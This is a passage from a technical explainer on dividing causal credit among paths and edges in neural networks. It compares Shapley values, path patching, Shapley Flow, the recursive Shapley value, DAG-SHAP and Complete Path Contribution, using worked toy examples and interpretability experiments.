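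In the hiker example, the recompute game gives ducking no credit. If ducking is added before the boulder, there is nothing to avoid, and if it is added afterwards, the hiker has already ducked in response. The boulder's share of 0 splits into a direct part of −0.5 and an indirect part of +0.5, which reveals the two opposing routes. Only the knockout game gives ducking credit, because in that game the boulder can be added while the hiker is unable to duck.

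Mueller advises combining tests: removing active components, activating inactive ones, using varied data, and searching over sets of components where possible. He also notes that nobody had yet shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. Usually, several components add to an effect, so each remains detectable. This was the case in the date-range task, where Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that removing one early MLP lowered the score by 0.37, removing another lowered it by 0.52, and removing both lowered it by 1.11. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by about 0.22, so the two MLPs overlap, but testing them individually would still find both.

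An average can also hide a head whose effect changes sign, such as L11H2. The midpoint between its effects with and without the name movers is −0.06 (own calculation), which would make it look almost irrelevant, although removing the name movers changes its effect more than that of any other backup head.

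## Giving credit to edges and paths instead of heads

A score for a whole head combines the effects of every path through it, so opposite effects along different paths can cancel. We can score each path separately by making the paths the players in the Shapley formula. Adding a path to a coalition then means patching clean values along that path, so this approach combines Shapley values with path patching.

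### Two paths as players

In the running example, y = A + 4B + 2AB, head A reaches the output by two paths, one direct and one through head B, which copies A. A path in the coalition carries A's clean value of 1, and an absent path carries its corrupted value of 0. The output is 0 with neither path, 1 with only the direct path, 4 with only the path through B, and 7 with both (own calculation):

| Path | Added first | Added second | Shapley share |
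|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Through B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Adding a path first is denoising, and adding it second makes the same difference as noising. Each Shapley share is therefore the average of the two path-patching scores, and these averages add up to 7.

With the heads as players, A had a direct part of 2 and an indirect part of 3, and B had a share of 2. With paths as players instead, the direct path still gets 2, and the path through B gets 5, which is the sum of A's indirect part and B's share. The mediated path's share always equals this sum when there is one cause and one mediator, as long as the mediator takes its clean value when the cause is clean (own calculation).

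Giving credit to paths can make the shares easier to interpret. In the backup example, y = 3A + 2B and head B switches on only when A is missing. With heads as players, A had an indirect part of −1 and B had a share of −1, which made B look harmful. With paths as players, the direct path receives 3 and the negative credit of −2 goes to the path through B, by which A switches B off (own calculation).

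### The choice of baseline

With heads as players, adding clean values to the corrupted run gave A 5 units and B 2, while removing them from the clean run gave A 4 and B 3. With paths as players, the shares are 2 and 5 either way. Each path is either clean or corrupted, so removing the direct path from the clean run leaves the same state as adding the path through B to the corrupted run (own calculation).

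This is useful in medicine when a trial compares two active drugs and neither is an obvious baseline. Suppose switching from the first drug to the second raises the outcome as in the running example. The pure direct effect is then 1 and the total indirect effect is 6, so 14% of the effect is direct. For the reverse switch, they are −3 and −4, so 43% is direct. Averaging over both orders gives direct and indirect effects of 2 and 5 for one switch and −2 and −5 for the other, so 29% is direct either way (own calculation).

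Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, recommend this kind of averaging. They note that using the reverse change for one route, as in Pearl's theorem, makes the result depend on which route comes first. They report that Plecko and Bareinboim, who helped develop counterfactual Shapley values, also suggest averaging as a solution.

Another method, path-wise Shapley effects (PWSHAP), focuses on a single binary variable, such as a treatment or a person's ethnicity. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a predictive model with a user-supplied causal graph.

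### More than two paths

Averaging a path's noising and denoising effects always gives its Shapley value when there are two paths, because each path can only come first or last. With three paths, a given path comes in the middle in a third of the orders, and neither noising nor denoising measures its effect there.

Suppose the output rises by 6 units only when three paths are all clean. Denoising one path gives 0 and noising it gives 6, so each path's average is 3 and the total is 9. The Shapley value gives each path 2 (own calculation). The average equals the Shapley value if paths interact only in pairs. For example, if an MLP computes the term 2AB, we can divide the running example into four paths, and both methods give them 1, 4, 1 and 1 (own calculation).

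The shares also depend on how a researcher groups the paths. If two of the three paths above are treated as a single player, that player receives 3 units, whereas the two paths received a total of 4 as separate players (own calculation). Without a rule for grouping, a researcher could change a route's credit by describing it in more or less detail.

### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) provides such a rule for causal graphs of input features. It assigns credit to edges, the arrows in the graph, and treats each edge as a channel that carries the current value of one variable to another. If an edge is off, the receiving variable keeps using the sender's baseline value.

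The method updates the graph depth first, which means that it follows each signal all the way to the output before sending another:

1. Set every variable to its baseline value, then change the source to its actual value.
2. Choose an order for the source's outgoing edges and send the new value along the first one.
3. Update the variable at the end of that edge, and continue in the same way along its own outgoing edges.
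4. Whenever a signal reaches the output, credit the change in output to every edge on the path it took.
5. Return to the last variable with unused edges and continue until every edge has carried its signal.
6. Repeat this for all possible orders of outgoing edges and average the credit.

In the running example, A can send its signal first to the output or first to B. If it goes to the output first, the direct edge adds 1 unit and the route through B then adds 6. If it goes to B first, that route adds 4 units and the direct edge then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 units to the edge from A to the output, and 5 units each to the edges from A to B and from B to the output (own calculation).

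The depth-first order follows from a requirement called boundary consistency. Explaining a system requires choosing a boundary between the data and the model. For example, B could be an input to the model or a component inside it. The credits on the edges that cross the boundary must add up to the total change in output, and an edge that crosses two possible boundaries must have the same credit for both. In the running example, the edges that cross a boundary just after A have credits of 2 and 5 units, and so do the edges that cross a boundary just before the output. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes this requirement as invariance to refinement of the causal model.

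Suppose a variable receives a signal along edge d and passes it on along edges b and c, while edge a carries a separate signal. If the variable belongs to the model, it responds to d all at once, so a's signal can't arrive partway through. If the variable belongs to the data, a's signal could arrive after b's but before c's. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg construct a case in which a receives credit only because of such interruptions, so its credit would depend on where the line between data and model is drawn. The depth-first rule excludes orders that allow these interruptions.

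The rule also solves the grouping problem. If two of the three paths in the earlier example begin with the same edge, that edge receives 3 units, each of its two branches receives 1.5, and the third path receives 3 (own calculation). These credits stay the same whether or not the explanation shows the branches separately.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency and edge versions of efficiency, linearity and the null-player property. They object that causal Shapley values reduce a feature's importance just because its effects are also in the graph. In a chain of copies, for example, the first component's share falls as the chain grows. With Shapley Flow, every edge carries the full unit of credit, however long the chain is (own calculation).

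Edge credits show how an effect travels, but they don't divide it among heads, because they aren't shares of a single total. In the chain, they add up to the number of edges, and only the credits of edges that cross the same line add up to the change in output. If we measure a head's importance by its outgoing edges, as Shapley Flow allows, A has 7 units and B has 5, or 12 together (own calculation).

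In one application, the researchers trained a model on health data from 9,932 people to predict survival. They compared a person aged 40 with a baseline aged 35:

- The marginal Shapley value of age was 0.10, where a positive value means higher risk.
- The asymmetric value was 0.16, because age also affects the prediction through blood pressure.
- The conditional value was −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk. This person's low blood magnesium suggested someone older than 40, so adding the actual age lowered the prediction.

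The edge credits show the direct effect of age and its effects through other variables, so a user can see why the marginal and asymmetric values differ. But the explanation is only as accurate as the causal graph, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg describe as an oversimplification. They tested the method on linear models, where it recovered the direct and indirect effects without error. In a linear model every order gives the same credits, so this test can't show whether the method divides credit for interactions well.

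### The recursive Shapley value

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, proposed another way to assign credit to edges, the recursive Shapley value. It starts at the top of the graph and works down:

1. Divide the total change in output among the source variables, with every later edge switched on.
2. Take one of these variables and switch its outgoing edges on and off in every combination. For each combination, calculate how much credit the variable would have received in step 1.
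3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the variable's credit among its outgoing edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the variables those edges lead to, until all the credit has reached the output.

In the running example, A receives all 7 units. It would have received 1 with only its direct edge and 4 with only its edge to B, so the direct edge receives 2 and the edge to B receives 5, as in Shapley Flow (own calculation).

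Singal and Michailidis prove that only this method satisfies four axioms for flows of credit. The requirements they discuss include conservation, meaning that the credit entering each intermediate variable equals the credit leaving it, and versions of the null-player and symmetry properties for edges.

The recursive Shapley value was developed partly because Pearl's path-specific effects can miss interactions. Suppose X₂ copies X₁, the output is X₁ × X₂, and X₁ changes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, but the path-specific effect is 0 for both the direct path and the path through X₂. The same happens with the drug that works only together with the proteins it activates. The recursive Shapley value gives ½ to each path (own calculation). In a linear model, which has no interactions, the recursive Shapley value equals the path-specific effect.

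The same criticism applies to denoising path patching, which also gives 0 for both paths. But 0 is the correct prediction for the effect of restoring either path alone. Singal and Michailidis accept that measures of single interventions are useful before someone acts, but they aim to divide responsibility for a change that has already happened.

### Where the two methods differ

The recursive Shapley value and Shapley Flow can disagree when a variable has several inputs and several outgoing edges. Suppose P and Q both change from 0 to 1, C is their sum, D copies C, and the output is

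y = C × D².

C and D then change from 0 to 2, and the output changes from 0 to 8. We want to divide these 8 units between C's direct edge to the output and the path through D (own calculation).

Switching off either route leaves the output at 0, because one of the two factors stays at 0. The routes are therefore equally necessary, and the recursive Shapley value gives each of them 4 units.

Shapley Flow sends the signals from P and Q separately. The first signal raises both C and the output from 0 to 1, and the direct route and the path through D each receive half of this unit. The second signal raises C from 1 to 2 and the output from 1 to 8. Averaged over the two orders, the direct route receives 2.5 of these 7 units and the path through D receives 4.5. In total, the direct route receives 3 units and the path through D receives 5.

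Shapley Flow gives more credit to the path through D because the output depends on the square of D, which matters once the signals start from a value other than 0. The recursive method misses this difference because it divides C's credit here using only C's first and last values.

Sun and colleagues criticise both methods for giving independent credit only to variables without incoming edges, even though an intermediate feature can also vary independently of its parents. The objection is weaker against Shapley Flow, because it adds a separate noise variable for each feature to represent this variation.

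DAG-SHAP also treats edges as players but requires the edges into a variable to come before the edges out of it. Each feature receives the credit of its outgoing edges, and the features' shares add up to the total change. In the running example, the edge from A to B receives 4⅔ units, A's direct edge to the output 2⅓, and B's edge to the output 0 (own calculation). A therefore receives all 7 units, as in the asymmetric version of causal Shapley values.

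B's edge adds nothing in any order, but it still affects the split between A's two edges, which would be 5 and 2 without it. B's edge has to come after the edge from A to B, so the edge from A to B comes before A's direct edge in two of the three allowed orders. A researcher who uses DAG-SHAP to compare direct and indirect routes should therefore check whether the result depends on edges that have no effect of their own.

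### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, assign credit to paths without forming coalitions. They move the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and measure how much each path contributes at every step. For a path through components h₀, h₁, …, h_L, where h₀ is the input and h_L the output, the contribution is

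C(path) = ∫ (∂h_L/∂h_{L−1}) × … × (∂h₁/∂h₀) × (dh₀/dα) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Each fraction is a derivative, which measures how strongly a small change in one component affects the next. Multiplying the derivatives gives the effect of a small change in the input along this path alone. The integral adds up these small effects.

The contributions of all paths add up to the full change in output, by the chain rule. Adding up the contributions of the paths from one input gives that input's score under integrated gradients, an established method for scoring input features. Adding up those of the paths through one neuron gives that neuron's contribution. The scores therefore agree at every level of detail. The formula is equivalent to a 2020 measure called influence paths, which Liu and colleagues credit. They add the proof that the contributions agree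 across levels and a faster search for the strongest paths.

In the running example, A and B both rise with α from 0 to 1 (own calculation):

direct path: ∫ (1 + 2α) dα = 2,

path through B: ∫ (4 + 2α) dα = 5.

These are the Shapley shares again. Liu and colleagues explain when the two methods agree, using a toy model with inputs a and b and output

d = a + b − ab.

Each input has a direct path to the output and a path through the product ab. With a baseline of 0, the scores are:

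| Path | Removing only this path | Keeping only this path | Shapley share and path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | a | a | a |
| a, through the product | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b, through the product | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b, direct | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

Removing a path corresponds to noising, and keeping only that path corresponds to denoising. As in the AND circuit, the removal scores count the product twice and the keeping scores leave it out. Path contributions and Shapley shares split the product equally between the two paths. If a and b are both 1, the output changes by 1, but the removal scores add up to 0 and the keeping scores to 2 (own calculation).

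The two methods agree whenever the network's output is multilinear in the paths' separate copies of the input. This means the output is a straight-line function of each copy when the others stay fixed, so it can contain products of different copies but no squares. Trained neural networks usually don't meet this condition.

The output y = C × D² doesn't meet it either, because the path through D enters as a square. As P and Q rise together, C and D rise smoothly from 0 to 2, which gives a third division of the 8 units (own calculation):

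| Method | C directly to the output | C through D |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Shapley value | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley Flow | 3 | 5 |
| Complete Path Contribution | 2⅔ | 5⅓ |

In this graph, the methods differ only in how many steps they use to move C from 0 to 2. The recursive method uses one step, Shapley Flow uses two, and Complete Path Contribution uses infinitely many. If 100 smaller inputs with the same sum replaced P and Q, Shapley Flow would almost match the last row (own calculation).

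### A test against path patching

Liu and colleagues compared path contributions with path patching in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active on images of the digit 3 but had little effect on the network's score for "3". The neuron affects this score through 16,384 paths. Many of these paths had strong effects in opposite directions, so the neuron's overall effect was small.

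The researchers then patched each of its 100 strongest paths in 3,001 contexts. In one context, they left the rest of the network intact. In the other 3,000, they reset each of the layer's other 127 neurons to its baseline value with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50%, using 1,000 contexts for each probability.

The path contributions differed from the patching effects by much less than much of the variation between contexts. The contributions also predicted the effect of patching all the neuron's positive paths, all its negative paths, or all 16,384 paths together.

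This supports using path contributions to summarize patching effects, but only for one neuron in a small network. The contexts also cover only part of what a Shapley value averages over. On average, at least half of the other neurons remained intact, while a Shapley value gives as much weight to contexts in which most of the other players are absent as to those in which most are present (own calculation).

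The other experiments used a model of the mouse retina and a vision transformer that classifies photographs. In the transformer, Liu and colleagues measured paths through pairs of attention heads in different layers. The positive and negative contributions of these paths largely cancelled, and the pattern of contributions varied between images of the same kind of object. The researchers did not test a language model, so it's unclear how well path contributions match path patching in a circuit like the one for indirect objects.

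In a language model, a researcher could use the corrupted prompt as the baseline and integrate from it to the clean prompt, but the line between the vectors for "Mary" and "John" passes through points that don't represent any word. The model's behaviour at those points would still affect the scores (own calculation). Path patching avoids this problem because its activations come from real prompts, although it can combine them in ways that no real prompt would produce.

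### The number of paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of a network. In GPT-2 small, one complete pass of Shapley Flow would have to send a signal along each of the 23 trillion paths through the attention heads. Computing exact Shapley values with individual paths as players is even harder, since even 100 paths form about 10³⁰ coalitions (own calculation).

Liu and colleagues reduce this computation by searching for the strongest paths first. For each partial path, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any full path that begins with it, then extends the partial path with the highest limit. In 11 minutes on a laptop, it found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network. But the search has no guaranteed maximum running time, and it needs too much memory for large models. In GPT-2 small, the derivatives between one pair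 of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

In a digit classifier with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of them were enough to account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the edges and almost 10% of the neurons in a layer. But 0.1% of the paths is still more than a million (own calculation).

Researchers who already know which group of paths they want to measure don't need to list the paths. Computing the total contribution of any group defined by its components and edges takes only one gradient calculation per step of the integral, and the digit experiment used 64 steps. In the indirect-object circuit, researchers could score all the paths from the S-inhibition heads through the name movers as one group this way. Exact Shapley values are also practical for a few groups, since five groups need only 32 runs per pair of prompts (own calculation).

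Neither kind of average predicts the result of a single intervention, and nor does a head's Shapley share. With only two paths, however, the four runs used to compute the Shapley shares also give all the path-patching scores, so a researcher can report both without additional computation (own calculation).
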